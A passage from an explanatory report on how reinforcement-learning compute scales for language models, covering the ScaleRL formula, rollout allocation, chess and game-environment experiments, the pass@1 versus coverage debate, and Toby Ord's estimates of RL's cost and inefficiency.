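It is harder to say how much OpenAI's announcement helped. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which companies put much more effort into an approach once somebody has shown that it works. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months despite limited public information. o1 could have had the same effect, because an expensive experiment is less risky for a company that knows it has already succeeded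 elsewhere.

One sentence in the *Nature* supplement complicates this explanation. It could mean that DeepSeek ran the Qwen2-Math experiments before o1 came out, or only that the base model was released before then. If the experiments did come first, DeepSeek already knew that the method worked, and the announcement could only have encouraged it to go further.

OpenAI's plots also suggested that accuracy would keep improving over at least a hundredfold increase in RL compute, which was a reason to continue a run after the early gains. But Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek attribute their confidence in scaling up to promising results from their own 30-billion-parameter model. The plots' axes had no units, so DeepSeek couldn't have used them to decide how large a run to plan.

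Secrecy therefore mainly protected lead time and the results of experiments. Rivals had to find out for themselves which rewards worked and how large a base model they needed. DeepSeek's paper later spared other teams some of that work, but MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, still used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI.

The 130 days between the public releases of o1 and R1 are a poor measure of how much time OpenAI gained, because OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023. There is also no comparable case in which OpenAI published the full method or kept even o1's existence secret.

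The record of open models in general has the same weakness. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison finds that they have trailed the best closed models by a roughly constant interval, even though the gap in training compute has grown. The steady lag does not show how much withholding methods slowed followers, because secrecy could have lengthened it while other influences shortened it. Researchers were moving between companies, and distillation was helping followers catch up. Meta and Alibaba were also reconsidering whether to release their best models openly, which could have affected the lag too.

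## Controlled experiments on reinforcement-learning compute

Other teams could learn from DeepSeek's papers how to run reinforcement learning on a language model, but not what a run ten times larger would achieve. Researchers had been able to make such forecasts for pretraining since 2020. To do the same for reinforcement learning, they needed a measure of performance that rises smoothly with compute, and enough chips to repeat the same training many times, changing one setting each time.

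### Why raw reward is hard to extrapolate

Pretraining loss falls gradually as compute grows, but researchers usually score a reinforcement-learning agent by its mean episode return, the total reward it collects in one attempt at a game or task, averaged over many attempts. In the OpenAI paper *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) pointed out that this return need not change smoothly. It depends on what the game's designer chose to reward. If an agent has to learn to steer, find a key and open a door before it scores anything, its return stays at zero through most of its progress and then jumps. A curve fitted to the flat stretch would predict no benefit from more training.

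Hilton and colleagues solved this problem with a measure called intrinsic performance. They trained a family of models of different sizes and scored each return by the smallest amount of compute with which any of the models reached it. If reaching 10 points takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOPs and reaching 12 points takes at least 10¹⁶, an agent with 12 points has ten times the intrinsic performance of an agent with 10. Across a range of environments, intrinsic performance followed a power law in model size and in the number of interactions with the environment. The best model size therefore grew as a power law in the amount of compute available, as it does in pretraining.

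Intrinsic performance can help a developer decide how large a model to train. However, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind paper by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), notes that it can't be used to predict how many points the model will score, because the best intrinsic performance at a given budget is just the budget itself.

Language models trained with verifiable rewards are easier to measure because each answer is right or wrong. Researchers can use the pass rate, which is the share of correct answers and lies between 0 and 1.

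### The ScaleRL formula

Khatri and colleagues, mostly working at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to study how the pass rate grows during reinforcement learning. Training R1-Zero had taken about 101,000 GPU-hours on older chips. Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from worked examples to write chains of thought. The team took about 53,000 mathematics problems, set 1,000 aside at random and trained on the rest. In the standard setup, each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 48 problems. Every 100 steps, the model answered each of the 1,000 held-out problems 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve.

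They fitted the points with an S-shaped formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

As an invented case, take a model that starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with B = 1 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours:

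| GPU-hours | C_mid/C | Pass rate | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.28 | |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 16,000 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 64,000 | 0.0625 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 256,000 | 0.0156 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

On a logarithmic axis, the points at 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 hours lie on a straight line. A developer who stopped at 16,000 hours and extended the line would expect a pass rate of 0.64 at 64,000 hours, which is above the ceiling. The straight lines in OpenAI's o1 plots do not rule out a similar flattening just beyond the plotted range.

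Pretraining researchers generally fit power laws, and Khatri and colleagues tried one too. The two formulas agree at high compute. When C is much larger than C_mid, 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x, so the S-curve becomes

R(C) ≈ A − (A − R₀)(C_mid/C)^B

which is a power law approaching A. At lower compute they differ, and the power law did badly. Fitted to the stretch from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. Fitted from 5,000 hours instead, it gave 0.74. The run actually levelled off near 0.65, and the S-curve gave 0.645 from either starting point. The team normally left out the first 1,500 hours, roughly one pass through the problems, because the pass rate rises quickly then and the early points of less stable runs are erratic.

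### The forecast to 100,000 GPU-hours

The team combined the settings that had worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the formula to the first 50,000. Results from the rest of the run lay close to the predicted curve. They repeated the test with Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, fitting the formula to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a 45,000-hour run, and the later results were again close to the forecast.

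This was an easier test than the size of the run suggests. The fitted values for the 100,000-hour run are A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. On this curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. Even if it had started from a pass rate of zero, the second half of the run could have added only about 0.03. Three repetitions of a smaller ScaleRL run gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way, and the team adopted 0.02 as its margin of error. A forecast of no change in the pass rate after 50,000 hours would have been nearly right too. The Scout forecast started earlier on its curve, at about 90% of the eventual gain.

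The run did show that the recipe stayed stable, unlike many others. In the same experiments, a version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Such breakdowns usually came from truncation, which happens when the model's answers grow so long that they hit the length limit before finishing. Once 10 to 15% of answers were cut off, training tended to deteriorate and not recover. A formula fitted to the early part of such a run can't predict the later results, however well it fits the early data.

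### Choices that raise the ceiling

The formula let Khatri and colleagues separate two kinds of improvement. A change might raise the ceiling, A, so that the model ends up better, or it might change B and C_mid, so that the model reaches the same ceiling with less compute.

Numerical precision had one of the largest effects on the ceiling. In Khatri and colleagues' system, some chips generate the rollouts and others update the model. The two groups run different software, so the same model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. GRPO and its relatives divide one of these probabilities by the other to decide how far to adjust the model, so rounding errors affect the size of the updates. MiniMax had found that the mismatch was worst in the model's last layer and had fixed it by calculating that layer with 32-bit numbers. When Khatri and colleagues added this fix to their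 baseline recipe, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

The rule for limiting updates also affected the ceiling. Under DAPO, a token whose probability has already changed too much stops contributing to the update. CISPO, another MiniMax method, caps the token's weight but keeps it in the calculation. Switching from DAPO to CISPO raised the baseline's ceiling considerably. Loosening DAPO's upper limit on probability changes first raised the ceiling and then lowered it.

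Other choices mostly affected efficiency. They included how to average over rollouts, whether to divide the advantages by a standard deviation, and how to coordinate the two groups of chips. Usually the groups take turns, so some chips sit idle. In PipelineRL, which ScaleRL uses, both groups work continuously, and the chips that write rollouts receive the updated model as soon as it is ready. The paper's abstract and main comparison treat this coordination as a matter of efficiency, but an appendix lists it among the few choices that shift the ceiling.

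The division into two kinds also depends on the rest of the recipe. In a second set of experiments, the team started from the finished ScaleRL recipe and reverted one component at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were within the margin of error, including those of the version without the precision fix and the version without CISPO. The increase from 0.52 to 0.61 was therefore specific to the baseline, which became unstable after about 3,500 hours. The formula gave the baseline a ceiling of 0.52, but the run couldn't have continued long enough to approach it. The team kept the precision fix because it improved results on Scout even within ScaleRL.

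Larger changes to the training setup moved the ceiling in ScaleRL as well. These are the fitted values for several of the long runs:

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
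| Joint training, mathematics problems | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
| Joint training, programming problems | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

The run with longer rollouts learns more slowly than the standard run but ends up higher. By these values, at 4,000 GPU-hours the standard run has made about 70% of its eventual gain, and the run with longer rollouts only 12%. A laboratory that relied on short comparisons alone would choose the wrong recipe, so Khatri and colleagues recommend fitting the curve and giving priority to the ceiling.

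All these ceilings are for held-out problems from the same collection as the training set. Scores on AIME 2024 also rose, but with small batches, the pass rate on the held-out problems kept improving after scores on outside tests had stalled.

### Dividing the rollouts

ScaleRL's formula gives the result of spending more on a fixed recipe. A developer also has to decide how to divide a budget, as the Chinchilla rule does for parameters and text. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied the division of rollouts. The total number in a training run is

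C = B_p × n × M

where B_p is the number of problems in each step, n is the number of rollouts per problem and M is the number of steps. R1-Zero's run, for example, was 32 × 16 × 10,400, or about 5.3 million rollouts. The same total could have gone to 128 rollouts per problem over 1,300 steps.

The researchers used about 120,000 hours on H200 chips and three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They varied n, the number of rollouts per problem, from 8 to 2,048. With little compute, small values of n gave the best results because the model needed many updates. As the budget grew, runs with small n levelled off and those with larger n overtook them. On a set of easy problems, which the model could already solve 30 to 60% of the time, the best value of n stopped rising at 512. On hard problems, with a starting success rate of at most 6.25%, it stopped earlier.

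More rollouts made the model more reliable on the easy set, raising the share of problems it solved in all four of four attempts. On the hard set, they helped it find rare correct answers, raising the share it solved at least once in four attempts. However, very large values of n wasted compute on hard problems where every attempt failed, and the average result on that set was better with fewer rollouts and more updates.

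Under a simple theory in which each problem is learned separately, more updates are better than more rollouts, but the experiments found the opposite at high budgets. Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, where an update that helps on one problem can hurt on another. After training on the easy set, the model almost never solved some problems that it had originally solved at least 30% of the time. With more rollouts per problem, the gains were spread more evenly.

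Khatri and colleagues had tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per problem and found almost no difference. The two studies' results are compatible, because the earlier study kept the total batch fixed and tested only the bottom of the later study's range. Developers can't assume that the figure of 512 will suit their own model, because it differed between base models and depended on the size of the training set. It fell to 256 when the training set shrank from 6,000 problems to 500, because the model began to overfit. The recipe for stable training also depended on how hard the problems were. Two common penalties, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that keeps its choices varied, improved training on the easy set and destabilised it on the hard one.

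Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, held total compute roughly constant and varied the shares used for writing rollouts, updating the model and scoring the answers. A program that checks a final answer uses almost no compute, but a process reward model is itself a language model, so it leaves less compute for rollouts and updates. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model reached its highest training reward when about 72% of compute went to updates with rule-based scoring, compared with about 44% with a process reward model.

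The best division of compute also changed with the test. Accuracy on held-out mathematics questions was often highest when updates got a large share, while scores from a separate judge of the reasoning steps tended to be highest with a middling share. These differences were small. The best accuracy under each of five scoring systems ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The experiments also used only two rollouts per problem. When scoring is simply right or wrong, two rollouts give GRPO something to compare only if exactly one is correct, which happens at most half the time. Wilhelm and Kao don't claim to have found a general law. Their breakdown of compute is more useful than the percentages they found, because a total in FLOPs doesn't show how much went to a reward model.

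### Pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Before reinforcement learning, developers have to decide how much compute to use for pretraining the base model. Varying the compute for both stages requires training many models from scratch, which is too expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues therefore used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on examples in which a chain of thought lists possible continuations of the game, move by move and without words. Finally, they trained the models by reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding them only if every move in the solution was right.

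The pretraining loss was a very good guide to the result. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, models with a lower loss on human games solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL compute. At the highest RL compute considered, the rank correlation was 0.99. It was weaker at low RL compute, and the loss predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than it predicted performance just before. Models that had seen more text in pretraining, or here more chess moves, also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues put both effects in one formula:

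R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, and f(L) is the pass rate at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It depends on the number of parameters N and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens T.

The team used these results to work out how to split a total compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little when it starts from a weak model. As the budget grows, reinforcement learning should get a larger share. In the best runs with the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%. The fitted formula gives a share of about 20% at the budget where the best model size is 50 million parameters, and 28% at the budget where it is 680 million.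 The pretraining budget should still follow the Chinchilla proportions.

This result agrees in direction with what developers did, since RL compute rose from a small share of R1's total to about half of Grok 4's. The percentages can't be applied to models of that size, because the calculations stop at 10²¹ FLOPs and Llama 3's pretraining took about 38,000 times as much. The team repeated part of the experiment with text, using a 1-billion-parameter model saved at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical pretraining. The same two relationships appeared, but all 14 versions came from a single pretraining run.

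The formula is a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute and has no ceiling. Shen and colleagues chose it because only the runs of their 20-million-parameter model were long enough to locate the ceiling of an S-curve. The other runs had not begun to level off. This is a practical problem for anyone using the ScaleRL method, because developers most want to know the ceiling before a large run, and the data needed to estimate it come mostly from late in the run.

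### Prediction in two game environments

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the same kind of agents as Hilton and colleagues had. They used Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and fighting, both of which generate new levels automatically. Because raw reward is uneven, they rated agents by wins instead. Every trained agent separately plays the same 1,024 levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a level counts as the winner, whatever the margin. The results give each agent an Elo rating, with a randomly acting agent set at zero.

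Elo rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. The researchers fitted the line to budgets of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs and tested it at ten and a hundred times the largest of these:

| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted gain per tenfold compute | 241 | 224 |
| Predicted rating at 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Best rating measured at 10¹⁸ | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Predicted rating at 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 1,393 | 2,267 |
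| Rating measured at 10¹⁹ | 1,312 | 2,186 |

At a hundredfold, both predictions were about 80 rating points too high, which means an agent as good as the forecast would have beaten the real one about 61% of the time. Zheng and colleagues count this as an accurate prediction, and it is much better than they got from mean return, which in Craftax hardly followed a line. The last tenfold step is less reassuring. Among agents of the sizes given by the law, Starpilot's rating rose by 210 points between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, fairly near the fitted 241, while Craftax's rose by only 123, little more than half of the fitted 224. One step isn't enough to establish that the line bends, but a developer planning another tenfold increase in Craftax would have reason to doubt the forecast.

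The predictions were still useful. The Craftax agent trained at 10¹⁹ FLOPs scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with the previous best published result of 20.6%. However, it also played for 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent played for 4 billion.

At smaller budgets, the researchers found that the best model size in Craftax didn't always grow with compute. The larger of two models was better at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, the smaller at 3 × 10¹⁴ and the larger again at 10¹⁵. They think the game's rules explain this. On most levels the agent must defeat eight enemies to open the way down, but on the first level the way is always open, though hard to reach. Agents first learn to fight, then learn to find the entrance, which brings more reward, and stop fighting. Since one skill replaces the other, the agent doesn't need a larger network, and the smaller model benefits from playing more games with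 the same compute. Records of which achievements the agents unlocked fit this explanation.

Zheng and colleagues argue from this that some environments may have no scaling law. Their evidence is a single reversal, with one algorithm, at budgets below the range used for the main fit, and the overall trend in Craftax still held. They have shown that rewards can interact in ways that have no counterpart in pretraining, where the model fits a fixed body of text, but they haven't found an environment without a law. A law measured in one environment is therefore weak evidence about another. The Elo measure is also limited, as the researchers acknowledge, because a rating has meaning only within the group of agents that produced it, so a forecast of 2,267 can't be used to work out how far into the game the agent will get.

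### Pass@1 and coverage

ScaleRL's ceiling is a limit on the average success rate of single answers. Reinforcement learning can raise that rate while lowering coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, across several model families, sizes and algorithms. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them, because they occasionally solved problems that the trained models no longer solved.

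Suppose that on each attempt, a base model has a 30% chance of solving any problem in one half of a set and a 1% chance in the other half. Training raises the 30% to 90% and lowers the 1% to zero. Accuracy with one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but with a thousand attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all the problems and the trained model solves only half. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve.

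If they are right, more RL compute brings a model's single-attempt performance closer to what it could already achieve with many attempts, and only a better base model raises that limit. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied that such comparisons had trained models too briefly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, with periodic resets to keep the run stable. They reported that the model learned strategies that the base model didn't produce even under extensive sampling.

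Later work suggests that both groups had observed real effects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, and gave them up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The most common pattern, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base Qwen model almost never solved, training on mathematics raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34% to 51%. On the CodeContests programming problems, training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics and code changed coverage in opposite directions.

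The same team sorted the Qwen model's solutions by their basic approach, such as checking every pair of items or using a binary search. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its solutions took an approach that hadn't appeared in any of the base model's 16 attempts at that question. The base model may already have been able to use these approaches, because a method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model chooses its existing approaches can raise or lower coverage, even without any new approaches.

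In the chess experiments, the researchers could calculate the probability of every legal move and so see which moves reinforcement learning strengthened. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move whose probability had been below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. These effects partly cancelled out, and for all but the smallest model, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts stayed almost flat during reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found that additional pretraining often raised that share more than reinforcement learning with the same compute.

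A user who gets one answer benefits from the gain in single-attempt accuracy whichever side of the dispute is right. The dispute matters more to someone who has a reliable checker and can run a thousand attempts, or who hopes that reinforcement learning alone will solve problems that the base model cannot. In mathematics, lucky guesses also inflate the base models' scores somewhat.

### Differences from the pretraining laws

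Pretraining laws and the ScaleRL formula both include a limit. The Chinchilla formula has a floor for the loss, and ScaleRL has its ceiling A. They approach these limits at very different rates. With the Chinchilla coefficients, ten times the compute, divided well between model size and data, removes about 30% of the remaining distance to the floor. In the standard ScaleRL run, where B is 1.92, ten times the compute removes about 99% of the distance left to the ceiling once the run is well past its midpoint. The model in that run goes from 10% to 90% of its eventual gain over roughly a tenfold increase in compute.

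The Chinchilla law lets the model and its training text grow with the budget, while ScaleRL's formula holds the model and the problems fixed and describes only what happens as training gets longer. A closer equivalent to the Chinchilla law would let the model, the problem set and the length of rollouts all grow together. Khatri and colleagues list such a law as future work, and the chess study covers part of it at a small scale.

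This makes OpenAI's training curve for o1 and o3 harder to interpret. A single run with ScaleRL's steepness would have flattened long before the end of the curve's ten-thousandfold range of compute. OpenAI may have added problems, lengthened the rollouts or changed the base model along the way, or its recipe may produce a curve that rises much more gradually. If OpenAI made such changes, the curve partly reflects those improvements, and extrapolating it assumes that more will follow.

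The fitted numbers also carry over less easily from one project to another than those for pretraining. Pure power laws fitted to pretraining loss nearly all have compute exponents close to 0.05. The Chinchilla formula gives about 0.15, but that figure describes only the part of the loss above its floor. In ScaleRL, mathematics and programming had different values of B within the same run. A pass rate depends on the problems in the set, so replacing a few hundred impossible ones with easier ones would raise A without any change in the model. Researchers also measure compute in different units. Khatri and colleagues use GPU-hours on a particular chip; Cheng, Xie and colleagues use rollouts; and the chess and game studies use FLOPs.

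The largest difference is in how far anyone has tested the forecasts:

| Forecast | Fitted up to | Tested at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 |
| ScaleRL, Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 |
| Starpilot and Craftax | 10¹⁷ FLOPs | 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 100 |
| GPT-4's pretraining loss | at most 1/10,000 of the final run | final run | at least 10,000 |

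The game agents are the only reinforcement-learning systems in the table that were tested at more than three times the fitted range, and they aren't language models. For language models, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that even forecasts for the later part of the same run varied in reliability with the training mixture and the subject tested. OpenAI increased training compute tenfold between o1 and o3, but no published experiment with a language model has tested a reinforcement-learning forecast over a tenfold increase.

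## Estimates from public data on released models

Researchers outside OpenAI can measure the slopes of the lines in its charts and compare the scores and prices of released models, but they can't rerun o1's training with ten times the compute. In October 2025, Toby Ord used the two o1 plots to argue that the gains available from small amounts of RL compute were nearly exhausted. Researchers at Epoch AI used similar public data and were more optimistic.

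### Two slopes from one announcement

Ord estimates from the plots that a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. He describes the RL slope as almost exactly half the test-time slope. In percentage points it is slightly more than half (33 against 60), but the halving is nearly exact in terms of odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The RL increase improved the odds about fourfold, from 1:2 to 2:1, and the test-time increase improved them about sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1. Two fourfold improvements make a sixteenfold one, so RL needs two hundredfold increases in compute, or 10,000-fold in all, to match one hundredfold increase in test-time compute.

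For smaller steps, ten times the RL compute doubles the odds, while ten times the test-time compute quadruples them. Doubling the odds therefore takes about three times the test-time compute. This gives Ord's working rule that ten times more reinforcement learning helps about as much as three times more tokens per answer.

He had several examples of the test-time slope. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, also rose from 20% to 80% on another set of AIME problems as test-time compute increased a hundredfold, and several families of OpenAI models improved at a similar rate on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For other combinations of model and test, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly. For the RL slope, he had only OpenAI's own AIME charts.

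The left-hand o1 plot also may not isolate the effect of RL, because OpenAI did not say whether it kept the chain of thought at a fixed length during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains were much longer by the end of its run. If o1's were too, part of the rise in the plot came from extra test-time compute, and RL improved performance at a fixed length by less than the plot shows.

### Checks on o3 and GPT-5

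Ord used the chart from the o3 livestream to follow the training curve further. Over a ten-thousandfold range of training compute, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%, which improves the odds about 21-fold. This agrees well with the sixteenfold improvement the rule predicts, but most of the chart covers o1's training again, on another version of the same exam.

A second check compares finished models. Under the rule, if o3 had ten times o1's RL compute, it should need about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, and OpenAI's charts show roughly that. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on GPQA Diamond and on the software faults in SWE-bench. Ord says this is consistent with another tenfold increase in RL compute. But OpenAI gave no such figure, and Ord inferred the increase from the rule itself, so the GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the rule.

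| Figure in the argument | Origin |
|---|---|
| Hundredfold range on both o1 plots | Read from the axis marks; a 2025 version with relative units agrees |
| o3 had 10 times o1's training compute | OpenAI's chart; that it means RL compute is an inference |
| GPT-5 had 10 times o3's RL compute | Inferred from token use |
| RL rose from 1% to 10% of pretraining between o1 and o3 | Assumed for illustration |
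| Grok 4's RL compute equalled its pretraining | xAI's chart |
| RL compute had grown about a millionfold by November 2025 | Ord's estimate |

Even in the comparison of o1 with o3, some of the token savings attributed to RL compute may have come from better training problems or a new base model.

### From ten thousand to a million

Ord also compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundred times more pretraining compute than the last. Drawing on Jones's Hex experiments and the work of Villalobos and Atkinson, he estimated that a similar boost would take about a thousand times more test-time compute. For the same gain, RL compute has to rise by twice as many orders of magnitude as test-time compute, six instead of three, so matching one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

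Ord calls this an educated guess, and the last step makes it fragile. Doubling the orders of magnitude squares the exchange rate, along with any error in it. Jones's mid-range figure was fifteen times the test-time compute for ten times the training compute. That implies 225 times the test-time compute for a hundred times the training compute, and 225 squared is about 50,000. The range Villalobos and Atkinson expected for most language tasks would give between ten thousand and a hundred million.

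Nobody had independently audited this chain of numbers as of April 2026, according to The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026). The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, was still deciding whether to audit it.

### When a tenfold increase stops being cheap

The cost argument needs none of these exchange rates. Count pretraining compute as 1 and RL compute as r. Multiplying the RL part by ten multiplies total training compute by

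(1 + 10r)/(1 + r)

| RL compute before the increase | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09× |
| 10% of pretraining | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8× |
| Equal to pretraining | 2 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 10 times pretraining | 11 | 101 | 9.2× |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. On those numbers, OpenAI spent about 9% more on training and got a benefit that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens for every answer. In the third row, where xAI's chart put Grok 4, getting the same benefit raises the total cost of training to 5.5 times its previous level. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total nearly tenfold. Ord estimates that the first millionfold increase in RL compute at most doubled the cost of training, and that another would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in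 Grok 4's data centre with five new data centres of the same size.

Compute isn't quite proportional to cost, as the R1 cost estimates showed. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes ranges of chip speeds whose midpoints imply that each RL FLOP takes twice as much chip time as a pretraining FLOP. If a model used equal FLOPs in both stages, RL took two-thirds of its chip time. Increasing its RL compute tenfold would multiply total chip time by seven, compared with 5.5 for total FLOPs.

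The other correction makes the step look more feasible, because companies use most of their research compute for experiments. If the final run used a quarter of that compute and the experiments stayed the same size, a 5.5-fold increase in the final run would only about double the total.

In May 2025, five months before Ord's essay, Josh You of Epoch AI considered how soon this point would come. He expected RL compute to reach the limit of total training compute within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about twenty months instead of four.

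He relied partly on the estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOPs for R1, which turned out to be far too high. The largest training runs used 10²⁶ FLOPs, about 170 times that figure, a gap that would take nine months to close at tenfold growth every four months. Starting from the corrected range of 10²² to 7 × 10²², it would take thirteen to sixteen months. He also warned that growth could stall earlier if developers ran out of suitable problems or had to spend heavily on finding out which ones worked.

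### Information per token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord had already offered a possible reason for the poor returns. It concerns how many bits of information a model can learn from each token it processes. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

A language model chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, and identifying one of them without any other information takes about 16 bits. Taking into account how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, when the model can make good use of the preceding text, identifying the next token takes only about 3 bits. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats, or 2.8 bits, is consistent with this.

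In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong score, the model writes a whole rollout before it gets any news. If it succeeds with probability p, the score carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. This is exactly 1 bit when p is 50%, but 0.47 when p is 10% and 0.08 when it is 1%. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for a rollout in the o1 period, which gives less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Longer tasks are worse. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, allowed o3 about 16 million tokens for each of its tasks. Ord guessed that about a million of those would be output. A single pass-or-fail score at the end then supplies under a millionth of a bit per token, so pretraining supplies about three million times as much.

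As Ord points out, these are upper limits on the information available, and a model may learn much less. Developers can also give partial credit, which raises the limit for RL, and much internet text isn't worth learning. The Chinchilla formula suggests lowering the pretraining estimate further, because its floor accounts for about 2.4 of the 2.8 bits per token, leaving only about 0.4 for a better model to remove.

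Ord guesses that RL can succeed while supplying so little information because it teaches a model a few things in great depth. DeepMind's game-playing agents reached superhuman scores on individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that the developers never had in mind, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised the people who released them. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL takes up more of the compute. There is some evidence against a strong version of this view. For example, the Qwen model improved on an unrelated planning task after training on mathematics.

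### Objections on LessWrong

Ord also posted his argument about the two slopes on LessWrong, a discussion forum, as *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). A commenter he addresses as Jacob pointed out that the information argument doesn't by itself explain the slopes. If RL always supplied a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP, the curve would shift right by four orders of magnitude but keep the same slope. For the slope to be shallower, RL must become less efficient as training goes on.

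Jacob suggested three ways this could happen. A model that is nearly always right learns little from another success, although that may apply equally to pretraining. Rollouts get longer as the problems get harder. A model can also overfit to its training problems, though developers can reduce overfitting by collecting more and better problems.

Ord accepted that his theory had the wrong shape and worked through the second suggestion. R1-Zero's rollouts grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If step s uses rollouts of length proportional to s, the compute for the whole run is proportional to s². A hundred times the compute then pays for only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises in a straight line with log s, then since

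log s = ½ log C + constant

its slope against log C is half what it would be with rollouts of constant length. If length grows as s^k, the slope is divided by k + 1. On this account, longer rollouts could explain a twofold difference in slope without any appeal to information. The pattern comes from one model, though, and DeepSeek doubled the length limit partway through the run.

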